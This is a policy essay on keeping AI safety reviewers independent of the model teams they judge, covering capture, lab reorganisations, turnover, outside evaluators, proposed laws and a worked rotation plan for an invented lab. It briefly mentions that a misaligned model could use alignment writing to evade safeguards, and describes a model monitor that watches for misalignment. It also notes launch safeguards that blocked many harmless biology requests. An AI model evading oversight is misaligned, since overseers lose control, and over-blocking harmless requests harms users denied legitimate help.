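"Safety staff" covers two jobs. Researchers build methods, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or writing software that watches for misbehaviour. Reviewers test a model and decide, or help to decide, whether the company may release it. Capture is a concern mainly for reviewers, because a reviewer who likes the model team may soften a verdict that other people rely on. Researchers who like the team can still build a good filter, and anyone who tests it can find its faults. Someone who designs a safeguard and later judges it is doing both jobs and reviewing their own work.

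Google's technical report on the Gemini 1.5 model (2024) describes two separate sets of tests. The developers ran one during training to improve the model. A group outside the development team ran the other, called assurance evaluations, at key milestones. This group kept its test questions from the developers and gave them only general lessons from the results.

A few senior people usually make the final decision on safety. Under the first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023), a Safety Advisory Group assessed the evidence on catastrophic risks and made recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he chose made the decision. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science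 officer. Rotation could not have distanced him from the company, because he helped to run it. If compulsory limits should depend on decision power, as the dispute over FDIC case managers suggests, they would apply first to the posts a company would find hardest to rotate.

OpenAI's 2023 framework set one-year terms for members of its Safety Advisory Group and let the company's leaders reappoint them, which OpenAI presented as a way to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Because leaders could renew the terms without limit, the framework did not cap tenure. Renewal could even weaken independence, since an adviser who wants to stay must please the leaders whose launches the group assesses. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind now rotates its safety reviewers, limits how long they serve or lends them out for fixed terms.

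### What closeness achieves at Google DeepMind

Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind, described the work in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) Shah's team mostly builds and installs safety measures, so his account covers the first of the two jobs.

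He said the hard part is getting a measure into the product. Google has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and those weights have to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once. The model must follow instructions, speak many languages, run quickly and be safe. A change that improves one of these can unexpectedly damage others, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they cannot fix every problem.

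For this reason, his team now needs people who will do the obvious useful thing and get it working more than people who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. He advised outside researchers to treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and to show exactly what a company should do and why it won't compromise the company's other requirements. Someone who works beside the product team can learn those requirements in a way an outsider can't.

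The same knowledge could make a reviewer lenient. A researcher who knows that a fix would slow the model down can look for one that slows it less, but a reviewer who knows this may start to accept the slowdown as a reason to approve the model without the fix. Adair Turner saw the same tendency in bank supervisors, who came to share the banks' goals. Working close to the development team therefore helps a company's safety researchers more clearly than it helps its reviewers.

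Google DeepMind tests models before launch for some present-day harms, such as helping to write a suicide note or inciting violence. Shah said, "if the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model." Numbers leave less room for favouritism than general impressions, provided someone other than the model team decides in advance what counts as sufficiently bad.

Shah is sceptical of firm safety commitments because the best methods change. A few years ago, some researchers wanted to include more writing about AI alignment in a model's training data so that the model could help with alignment research. Many now prefer to filter such writing out, partly because a misaligned model could use it to evade safeguards. His objection is a good one for technical promises, but it is weaker against a tenure limit, because a rule that reviewers must move after a set number of years doesn't depend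 on which training method turns out to be best.

### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has changed the position of its safety staff more visibly than its rivals have.

| Date | Change | Position of safety staff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people | A separate team led by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike |
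| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI closed the team | Its members joined other research groups |
| September 2024 | The board gave its safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, power to delay launches | Directors could overrule managers |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage left, and OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on preparing for advanced AI | Its members moved to other teams |
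| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving | Safety teams were to report to the vice president of research |

When Leike resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team did research and did not approve models, so closing it reduced separate research more than it reduced independent review.

The 2026 change bears more directly on review. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-presidential post. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, set out the new reporting line in a memo, according to Jiemian News' *OpenAI安全系统负责人据悉将离职* (2026).

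The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described this as part of a restructuring. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

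The dispute matters because that team's work was similar to a reviewer's. If OpenAI divided its members among research teams, each now works inside a host team without the support of a central group. If the team remains, it may still be part of an organisation whose head is also responsible for building models. In both cases, a reviewer who leaves one research team may return to the same chain of command.

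There is a good case for the merger. If Shah is right that the bottleneck is getting safety measures into a model, an executive who controls both groups can order the model team to make room for them. But the merger makes approval less independent, because the same executive also wants the model to ship. A company could merge the research and still have its reviewers report elsewhere, as Toshiba's new auditors report to the audit committee.

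### Turnover

A tenure limit has little effect if people leave before they reach it, as the NRC found with its resident inspectors. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, estimated in its 2025 talent market report how many employees were still at each AI company after two years. If people leave at a steady rate, those estimates also imply the yearly departure rate and the share who would stay five years.

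| Company | Still there after two years | Leaving each year | Still there after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 37% |

The last two columns are rough because departures are rarely steady and the estimates cover all staff, not only safety reviewers. The estimates also leave out people who change jobs within the company. Even so, nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's staff would leave before a five-year limit applied to them. The yearly rates are similar to those for NRC resident inspectors in the 1990s, although the NRC also counted moves to other jobs in the agency.

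High turnover brings host teams new reviewers even without a rotation rule, but at unplanned times. A reviewer who resigns may leave no handover, and may not have expected a successor to read the file. The prospect of exposure by a successor is also a weak deterrent for someone with several job offers, as it was for the bankers Kecht and Schneider studied, and AI safety specialists have had a very good job market. These companies may therefore benefit more from a minimum stay and well-kept files than from a maximum stay.

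### Shares in the company under review

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, so a safety reviewer on staff may have much of their wealth in the company whose model they are judging. Delaying a launch could then cost the reviewer money. The SEC's independence rules, by contrast, bar an audit partner from owning shares in a client. Individual reviewers' holdings are generally private.

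Moving the reviewer to another research team does not change this, because the shares are in the whole company. The problem is probably milder at Google DeepMind, since the value of shares in its parent, Alphabet, also depends on businesses such as search advertising. The value of OpenAI or Anthropic shares depends much more directly on the next model.

Shares can also affect what people say after leaving. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. A reviewer under such terms would have had reason to keep quiet about a bad approval both before and after leaving. A company can deal with the shares without moving anyone, by paying reviewers in cash or by fixing the value of their shares when they take the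 post.

### A small pool of qualified people

Rotation also needs enough qualified people to fill each post when its holder leaves. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that employees of the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. That is a reason to hire them as evaluators, but many evaluators will then have friends or former colleagues at the companies they check.

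The career moves of people who write about AI policy show how small the field is. Six of the 18 writers and advisers behind *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law (Ziosi, 2026), had changed jobs by the time it came out. One had gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California Office of Emergency Services. These moves do not suggest that the report was biased, but they do show that a rule barring evaluators from any company where they have a former colleague might leave nobody to do the work.

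Demand for evaluators is also growing. According to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026), California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. If several governments and companies start hiring in the same year, the evaluators who know one company best will be expensive to replace there and in demand elsewhere.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

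METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has had some of the closest access of any outsider. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which shows that an outsider with inside access can contradict the company that granted it.

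Anthropic redacted from public view most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, which removes one kind of dependence, but its staff have personal ties to them. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently joined METR. METR also investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, after the investigation had ended, according to a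 METR spokesperson.

Conflicts of interest that come from a marriage or a former employer exist on the first day of a tour, so a tenure limit would do nothing about them. Disclosure and a bar on particular reviews suit them better. Under a rule like the IIA's for internal auditors, a reviewer who had just left Anthropic would spend at least a year reviewing other companies' models.

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), after the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The signatories want these evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also say that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisations or have other significant business with them, and that no payment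 should depend on the findings. These conditions cover money and control, which can compromise an evaluator from the first day, but not familiarity, which could grow over several years even in an evaluator who meets them all.

The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluating organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ. This could provide some of the benefits of rotation while letting evaluators keep what they have learned about the company. If two evaluators examine the same model and only one finds a serious fault, someone will ask why the other missed it.

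### Proposals to station evaluators inside companies

Lawmakers have since proposed several versions of outside review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three in the US Congress. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico obtained and *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports on a state bill. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions a Hungarian proposal for the European Union.

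| Proposal | Who would check | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, US discussion draft | Government evaluators | They would work inside companies and test models before internal or public use |
| MONITOR Act, US bill | Independent organisations | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, US bill | Independent organisations | It would set no binding federal safety standards |
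| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators on a Commerce Department register | The company could pay them if payment did not depend on the results |
| Assure Act, California | Outside safety auditors | They would work inside major AI companies |
| Hungarian proposal | EU safety teams | They would work inside the leading companies |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the NRC's resident inspectors. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The announcement includes no limit on how long an evaluator can stay at one company or on taking a job there later. Both limits would matter because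 the companies can offer far more than a government salary. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, which leaves time to write such rules.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counted roughly five leading AI companies, and argued that with so few, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Five companies are enough for rotation, since an evaluator on three-year tours would need 15 years to work at all of them. The harder problem is that the companies are rivals. A resident inspector who moves between nuclear plants knows little that would hurt the first plant's owner. An evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Google would know about unreleased models and training methods, and the evidence Anthropic withheld shows how seriously companies take this risk. Rotating evaluators through the government's own offices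 for a while would let some of that knowledge go out of date, but each evaluator would then spend less time inside a company.

Outside evaluators may also rely on the company's own standards to interpret what they find. Martino Lena points out that the EU's AI Office can now demand documents and run its own tests, but that the companies still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. An evaluator who learns these standards from the host may come to treat them as the only sensible ones. An evaluator who had already worked inside another company would know that other standards exist, which is one of the stronger arguments for rotating evaluators between companies.

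### Who chooses the auditor

In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline is part of carrying out a voluntary accord that the companies signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

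A company that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. In the factory audits that Short, Toffel and Hugill studied, who paid for the audit mattered more than whether the auditor had visited before. If AI audits work similarly, changing who selects and pays the auditor would achieve more than changing the auditor every few years.

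The FRONTIER Act would instead have a new Commerce Department official license and oversee the independent organisations, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The July 2026 version would also have GAO report every year on whether auditors were staying independent of the companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. GAO's experience with the FDIC suggests that these reports will be more useful if auditors have to record who changed a finding and why.

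### Pressure from above

Staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The arrangement has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

This pressure comes from the reviewer's superiors, not from the host company as capture does. A White House that wants an American company to release a model quickly could press for a favourable result, and one in dispute with a company could press for a harsh one. Moving evaluators between companies would not help, because they would still answer to the same officials. Frequent moves could make things worse if those officials controlled them, since they could describe the removal of a stubborn evaluator as routine rotation. A minimum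 stay, with written reasons for any early move, would make that harder.

The choice between government and private evaluators therefore depends partly on whether one worries more about influence from the companies or from the government. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a government-run assessment as more independent, meaning independent of the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for accredited private auditors rests partly on the view that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Private auditors are further from the White House but more exposed to financial pressure from the companies. Under either system, evaluators have some protection against both kinds of influence if they record their findings before any manager or official sees them, in a file that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

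## A worked rotation plan for an AI lab's safety reviewers

Suppose an AI lab has 12 research teams and stations one safety reviewer with each. A central group employs the reviewers, and its head answers to a committee of the board, not to the executive who runs research. The reviewers test what their teams build and write findings on whether it is safe to use or release. Two approvers in the central group each read the findings from six teams and sign the release approvals.

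The lab is invented, and every figure in the table is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Embedded reviewers | 12, one per team |
| Learning time | 4 months |
| Reviewers leaving their posts by choice | A constant rate of 0.25 a year |
| Time in the central group between tours | 6 months |
| Time to hire a replacement | 3 months |
| Cost of one reviewer, including shares and overheads | $600,000 a year |
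| Major model releases | One every 67 days |
| Serious findings | One per reviewer per month |

The learning time is the least certain input. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants said they needed one to two years. The four months assumed here is plausible only if reviewers arrive knowing the lab's testing tools and need to learn only the team's code, experiments and habits. The departure rate is somewhat higher than the rate for whole AI companies because it includes reviewers who take other jobs in the same lab.

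### Who has to move

The plan covers the 12 embedded reviewers and the two approvers. The approvers seldom sit with a team, but they need a tenure limit more than the reviewers do, because each can soften the findings of six reviewers. They also have more to learn, so their tours should last 36 months. The two tours should start 18 months apart so that one approver always has at least 18 months of experience.

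Safety researchers who build filters or training methods for a team can stay with it as long as they like, provided someone else judges what they build.

### Tour length

If reviewers leave early at a constant rate *a* per year, the chance that one is still in post after *t* years is e^(−at), and the average tour under a limit of *T* years is (1 − e^(−aT)) ÷ a.

| | 12-month limit | 24-month limit | 36-month limit |
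|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient share, no departures | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| Moves a year, no departures | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Average tour, with departures | 0.88 years | 1.57 years | 2.11 years |
| Moves a year, with departures | 13.6 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Reviewers who reach the limit | 78% | 61% | 47% |

About three reviewers a year leave by choice under any of these limits. The limit itself moves another 10.6, 4.6 or 2.7 a year, depending on the limit. Longer limits reach fewer people, with a five-year limit moving 29 per cent of reviewers and a ten-year limit 8 per cent. A lab with a long limit could believe that it rotates its reviewers when most of them are quitting.

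Even so, a limit matters more than the share of people it moves would suggest, because the reviewers who stay hold their posts for years. Without a limit, reviewers with more than two years on the same team would hold 61 per cent of the posts at any moment, or about seven of the 12. Those reviewers are the most likely to have grown close to their hosts.

Departures also lower the proficient share, because they cut some tours off soon after the learning is done. If *L* is the learning time in years, the share of time that a post has a proficient reviewer is

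(e^(−aL) − e^(−aT)) ÷ (1 − e^(−aT))

The next table multiplies that share by 12 to give the average number of proficient reviewers.

| Learning time | 12-month limit | 24-month limit | 36-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9.8 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| 4 months | 7.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 8 months | 3.7 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| 12 months | 0 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

The lab could lengthen the tour until another year would add less than one proficient reviewer. If learning takes four months, going from 12 to 24 months adds almost two proficient reviewers, and going on to 36 adds only 0.6, so the lab should choose 24. If learning takes two months, a 12-month tour is enough. If it takes eight months or more, the limit should be at least 36. The threshold of one reviewer is arbitrary, since nobody has measured how much independence a reviewer loses in a third year beside the same team. But the lab can measure learning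 time instead of guessing it, by recording how long the approvers have to correct each newcomer's findings.

### Months or model generations

Reviewers at an AI lab have to keep learning new models because the team soon replaces each one, whereas a plant inspector can learn a reactor once. The table shows how quickly this happens, using dates from OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers, except for the last date, which comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). It leaves out smaller and special-purpose models.

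| Model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The invented lab's release schedule uses the average gap of 67 days. A reviewer on a 24-month tour would see about 11 releases, the first two by about the time she finished learning the job. The move from GPT-5 to GPT-6 took almost 13 months, so the same tour would cover nearly two whole-number generations.

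Some of these releases changed what a reviewer has to check. GPT-5.4 had a built-in ability to operate a computer from screenshots. GPT-5.6 could coordinate several agents, in a trial version. GPT-6 Astra came with a monitor that checks for signs of misalignment while the model works and can stop a conversation for review. A reviewer who learned to test GPT-5 in August 2025 would have had to learn three new kinds of test within 13 months.

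Models also improve quickly within one generation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the score on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, rose from 32.4 to 49.1 per cent between the two versions. Scores on a cybersecurity test rose from 61.7 to 76.3 per cent between the matching versions of Mythos, the more restricted model. A reviewer who decided in September that a team's model was too weak to attempt some kind of attack could not safely rely on that judgement in November.

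Labs also retire old models. By the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12 months, Opus 4 lasted 13 and Sonnet 4.5 was due to be retired after 14. On that pattern, a reviewer on a 24-month tour will outlast the model she started with. Her successor will then have trouble checking her old approvals, because that requires testing the old model. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. The invented lab should go further and keep each approved version usable by its reviewers for at least one full tour after release.

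The lab should limit tours by months rather than by model releases, because reviewers and the team grow familiar through months of shared meetings and favours, and a new model version does not reset that familiarity. At OpenAI's pace, a limit of four releases would have lasted less than nine months on average. The reviewer would have been proficient for little more than half of that time, and faster releases would shorten the tour further. A limit of two whole-number generations would have lasted about 26 months, but only because of how OpenAI numbered its models.

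The release calendar is still useful for choosing the exact rotation date. Suppose a newcomer spends one of her four learning months on the model and three on the team. If she arrives when the lab moves to a new generation, the outgoing reviewer would have had to spend that month on the new model anyway. Rotation then adds three months of learning instead of four, and the proficient share of a full 24-month tour rises from 83 to 88 per cent. Frequent new models therefore weaken the usual argument against rotation, because they make more of an experienced reviewer's knowledge outdated.

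### Minimum stay and staggered starts

The minimum stay is 12 months, three times the learning time. At the assumed rate, 22 per cent of reviewers would resign before then. A research director who wants to remove a strict reviewer after five months must give a written reason, and the chair of the board committee must agree. The central group can still remove a reviewer for poor work, but it must follow the same procedure.

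With 12 posts and a 24-month limit, an even schedule has one planned move every two months. That is about one per release, so only one team in 12 would have a planned change of reviewer at any release. The start is harder to schedule because all 12 reviewers begin together. To spread their first moves evenly over two years, the lab would have to break either the minimum stay or the limit once. It is better to break the limit. One reviewer leaves every two months from month 14 to month 36, so six of them stay past 24 months. The normal limit applies to every later tour.

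Resignations will soon disturb this pattern, because each replacement starts a new tour on an unplanned date. The central group can restore the spacing by ending some tours a few months early, once those reviewers have served the minimum stay. The spacing matters most for teams that work on the same model, such as the team that trains it and the team that builds its safeguards. Their reviewers should change at least four months apart, so that at least one of them has always finished learning the job.

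### Handover around a release

A reviewer should leave just after a release decision. If she leaves just before it, the lab loses the person who knows the model's weaknesses when it most needs her, and her successor has to face an impatient team with a launch date. A host team that disliked her doubts would also have a reason to press for the move then, and she could leave her successor to decide a hard case that she had been avoiding.

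Releasing a model often involves more than one decision. After several weeks of looking for weaknesses, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a limited group on 26 June 2026 (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). It opened the model to everyone on 9 July. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's model on 30 September as coming soon, and Kavukcuoglu reported its general release on 13 October. Both gaps were 13 days. During such a gap, a company can learn from the first users and still change its mind, so the reviewer should stay until the general release.

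Work on safeguards can continue after that. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran internal safety evaluations and had people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. At launch the system passed risky questions to a weaker model, and an Anthropic manager called the settings deliberately conservative. Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards so that they blocked far fewer harmless requests. At the invented lab, the successor would judge a change like that and would need to know why the first settings were strict. The outgoing reviewer should therefore write down which safeguards she would be willing to relax, and on what evidence.

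A one-month handover fits around these dates. The successor first reads the files alone and writes down her questions. She joins the team two weeks before the expected decision and watches the outgoing reviewer make it. The two then work together through the limited release, and the outgoing reviewer leaves after the general release. About eight weeks later the successor makes her own first decision with less than three months of experience, so a reviewer from the central group should read that approval with her. The NRC allows up to a year of overlap at a nuclear plant, but a year would be half of a 24-month tour.

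An extra month of a reviewer's time costs $50,000. Reviewers who resign seldom overlap with a successor, so the lab pays for the extra month only when a move is planned.

| Limit | Planned moves a year | Cost of one-month handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10.6 | $530,000 |
| 24 months | 4.6 | $230,000 |
| 36 months | 2.7 | $130,000 |

With a 24-month limit, the handovers come to about 3 per cent of the $7.2 million that the 12 reviewers cost. The lab probably does not recover that money through ordinary output. If a newcomer is half as effective while learning, a month of handover has to replace two months of learning alone for the lab to break even. The better reason for handovers is that they prevent a team from going through a release with only a reviewer who is new to the team to check it.

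### Back in the central group

After a tour, the reviewer spends six months in the central group before joining another team. At the assumed rates, about two reviewers would be there at any time. They read newcomers' first approvals, compare how several teams handle the same problem, update the lab's shared tests for the newest models, and fill vacancies.

The last job matters more than it sounds. If three reviewers leave each year and each post takes three months to fill, an average of 0.75 posts would be empty. Two experienced reviewers can cover that, although a cover reviewer is also new to the team. The lab would have to hire three or four people a year, nearly half of those starting a tour. New hires don't know the lab's tools, so they may need more than four months. Starting them in the central group for a few weeks would help.

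The lab should not fill these six months with work for the former host, because the spell is also meant to loosen that tie.

Reviewers have a three-year cooling-off period before they can review the same team again, which is long enough for a full tour elsewhere with a spell in the central group before and after it. The lab loses little by making them wait this long, because at the assumed departure rate fewer than half would still be in the job three years later. A reviewer who wants to become a researcher can join her former host team after 12 months and any other research team at once, because a long ban could push good reviewers to rival labs. If she starts discussing a research job with a team she reviews, she stops reviewing it that day.

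A researcher who becomes a reviewer cannot review their former team for two years, or longer for any work their own decisions still affect. For example, the next three versions of a model may use the same data the researcher chose for an earlier one.

### Pay, appraisal and extensions

The central group pays the reviewers and writes their appraisals. Host teams can comment in writing on whether a reviewer understood the work and answered promptly, but they do not score reviewers. No bonus depends on a launch date or the number of findings. The same terms apply to researchers on loan, who also need rules about the post they return to, like those for internal auditors on secondment.

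The lab should allow extensions only for a short list of reasons, which could be that a release decision is due within three months, the reviewer is still investigating an incident, or no qualified successor exists. The head of the central group can approve extensions of up to three months. Longer extensions, up to six months, need approval from the chair of the board committee, because the head of the group saves trouble and money by leaving people in place. The host team can't ask for an extension, because its eagerness to keep a reviewer wouldn't show whether the reviewer is excellent or lenient.

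Releases come often enough that the first reason for an extension could apply to almost every tour, so the lab should tell all staff each year how many extensions it granted. Under the 24-month limit, four or five reviewers a year reach the end of a full tour. If more than one of them gets an extension, either the limit is too short or the central group has too few people.

### What 12 posts can show

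Four records would help the lab to judge the plan.

| Record | Worrying sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per reviewer, by month of tour | A steady fall in the second year | The team has fixed its problems |
| Findings by a successor in the first four months that the predecessor could have made | Several from one predecessor | The successor is stricter, or the tests have improved |
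| Findings that an approver overruled | Most of them from one team or by one approver | One reviewer raises weak objections |
| Months in which posts stood empty | More than the central group can cover | A brief run of bad luck |

For the second record, the lab should count a finding only if the evidence for it was already in the file or in the old model. This is the same test as for loan officers.

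The lab will have few findings to compare. Suppose each reviewer makes one serious finding a month. If time with a team had no effect, two years would yield 288 findings, about 162 from reviewers in their first year with a team and 126 from those in their second. At the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real change), the lab could detect only a fall of about 28 per cent or more in the rate of findings. The Florida restaurant inspections suggest a loss of attention nearer 15 per cent, which would take more than eight years to detect. Detecting the 4 per cent difference in factory audits would take over a century. These estimates are optimistic because they ignore differences between teams and between reviewers.

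The other records provide even less evidence. Two years would bring about 15 changes of reviewer. If three of the 15 successors found an old problem, the true rate could be anywhere from 4 to 48 per cent. If the two approvers overruled 14 findings in a year, with one overruling nine and the other five, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about four times in ten.

The lab can respond by investigating each exposed problem individually, since it would learn more from one serious failure that a reviewer saw and left out of her file than from a trend line. It can also collect comparisons faster. If every reviewer re-reads one file from another team each quarter, without seeing the original conclusion, the lab gets 48 direct comparisons a year. Those would show which reviewers are unusually lenient and whether the leniency grows with time on a team, but they would not reveal anything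 the first reviewer never wrote down.

### The case for leaving people in place

Expertise is scarce and specialised. In late 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which approved security staff can use to reproduce vulnerabilities and verify fixes, and GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model for approved organisations. A reviewer who can judge one may not be able to judge the other. If only two of the 12 teams do biology, their reviewers can rotate only by swapping posts. Each would then be reading the other's old approvals, and they could easily exchange favours. For such posts the lab may have to bring in an outside specialist or accept long tours with a second reader.

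The strongest objection to the plan is that rotation could also drive people away. If the prospect of moving raised the departure rate from 0.25 to 0.35 a year, the proficient share under a 24-month limit would fall only slightly, from 80 to 78 per cent, but the lab would lose 4.2 embedded reviewers a year instead of three. In a small field, those people might take years to replace, and some would go to rivals.

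Frequent model releases reduce what a lab loses when it moves a reviewer, but a reviewer who has seen ten releases on one team may recognise a fault that has come back, or know that a test with reassuring results has been wrong before. A newcomer has only the file, which may describe a model the lab has already retired.

Trust is harder to measure. If a half-finished result looks bad, a researcher will show it to a reviewer who has handled such results sensibly before, but may wait for an explanation before showing it to a new one. The lab can avoid some of this loss by attaching access to code, training records and internal discussions to the post, so that a new reviewer has it from the first day without relying on anyone's goodwill. Researchers will still take time to start giving a new reviewer informal warnings, and a reviewer who gets them only because the team thinks of her as one of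 its own is already at risk of capture.

### Alternatives to moving everyone

Rotation reduces the hypothetical lab's review capacity by about one full-time reviewer. With no limit, about 11 of the 12 reviewers would be proficient, compared with 9.6 under the 24-month limit. If reviewers who are still learning are half as effective as proficient ones, that difference amounts to a loss of about 0.7 of a reviewer, and handovers take up another 0.4.

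For nearly the same money, a second reviewer from the central group could check every release approval. Twelve teams with five or six releases each a year would need about 66 approvals. At three days each, the checks would take 198 working days, or about 0.9 of a person. This would put a second reviewer on every release, whereas a successor arrives only once every two years. But a second reviewer who works only from the file will usually miss anything the first reviewer left out. To catch omissions, they would also need to talk to the team and rerun a few tests, so three days may not be enough.

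Short swaps take less reviewer time. Each reviewer could spend two weeks a year with another team, as NRC resident inspectors spend at least one week at another plant. That takes 24 reviewer-weeks a year, and the work continues throughout. The lab should arrange the swaps in a ring, with the reviewer from team 1 going to team 2, the one from team 2 to team 3, and so on, so that no two people check each other. Two weeks is long enough to notice a missing test or an odd habit, but probably not to find a problem that the team would prefer to hide.

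The least disruptive option is to rotate only the approvers. Two people on 36-month tours would mean one planned move every 18 months, and the teams would keep reviewers who know them well. The limit would also apply to the people who make the decisions. This works best if the embedded reviewers only gather evidence and the approvers judge it. If the embedded reviewers' opinions usually decide the outcome, a new approver will mostly approve the conclusions of people who have been with the same team for years.

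A lab with only four or five review posts, or one where reviewers need a year to learn the work, would do better to move the approvers and run swaps than to adopt the full plan. The lab in this example has 12 posts and its reviewers learn the work in four months, so it can rotate everyone. It should still add a second reader for the few teams whose reviewers it cannot replace.
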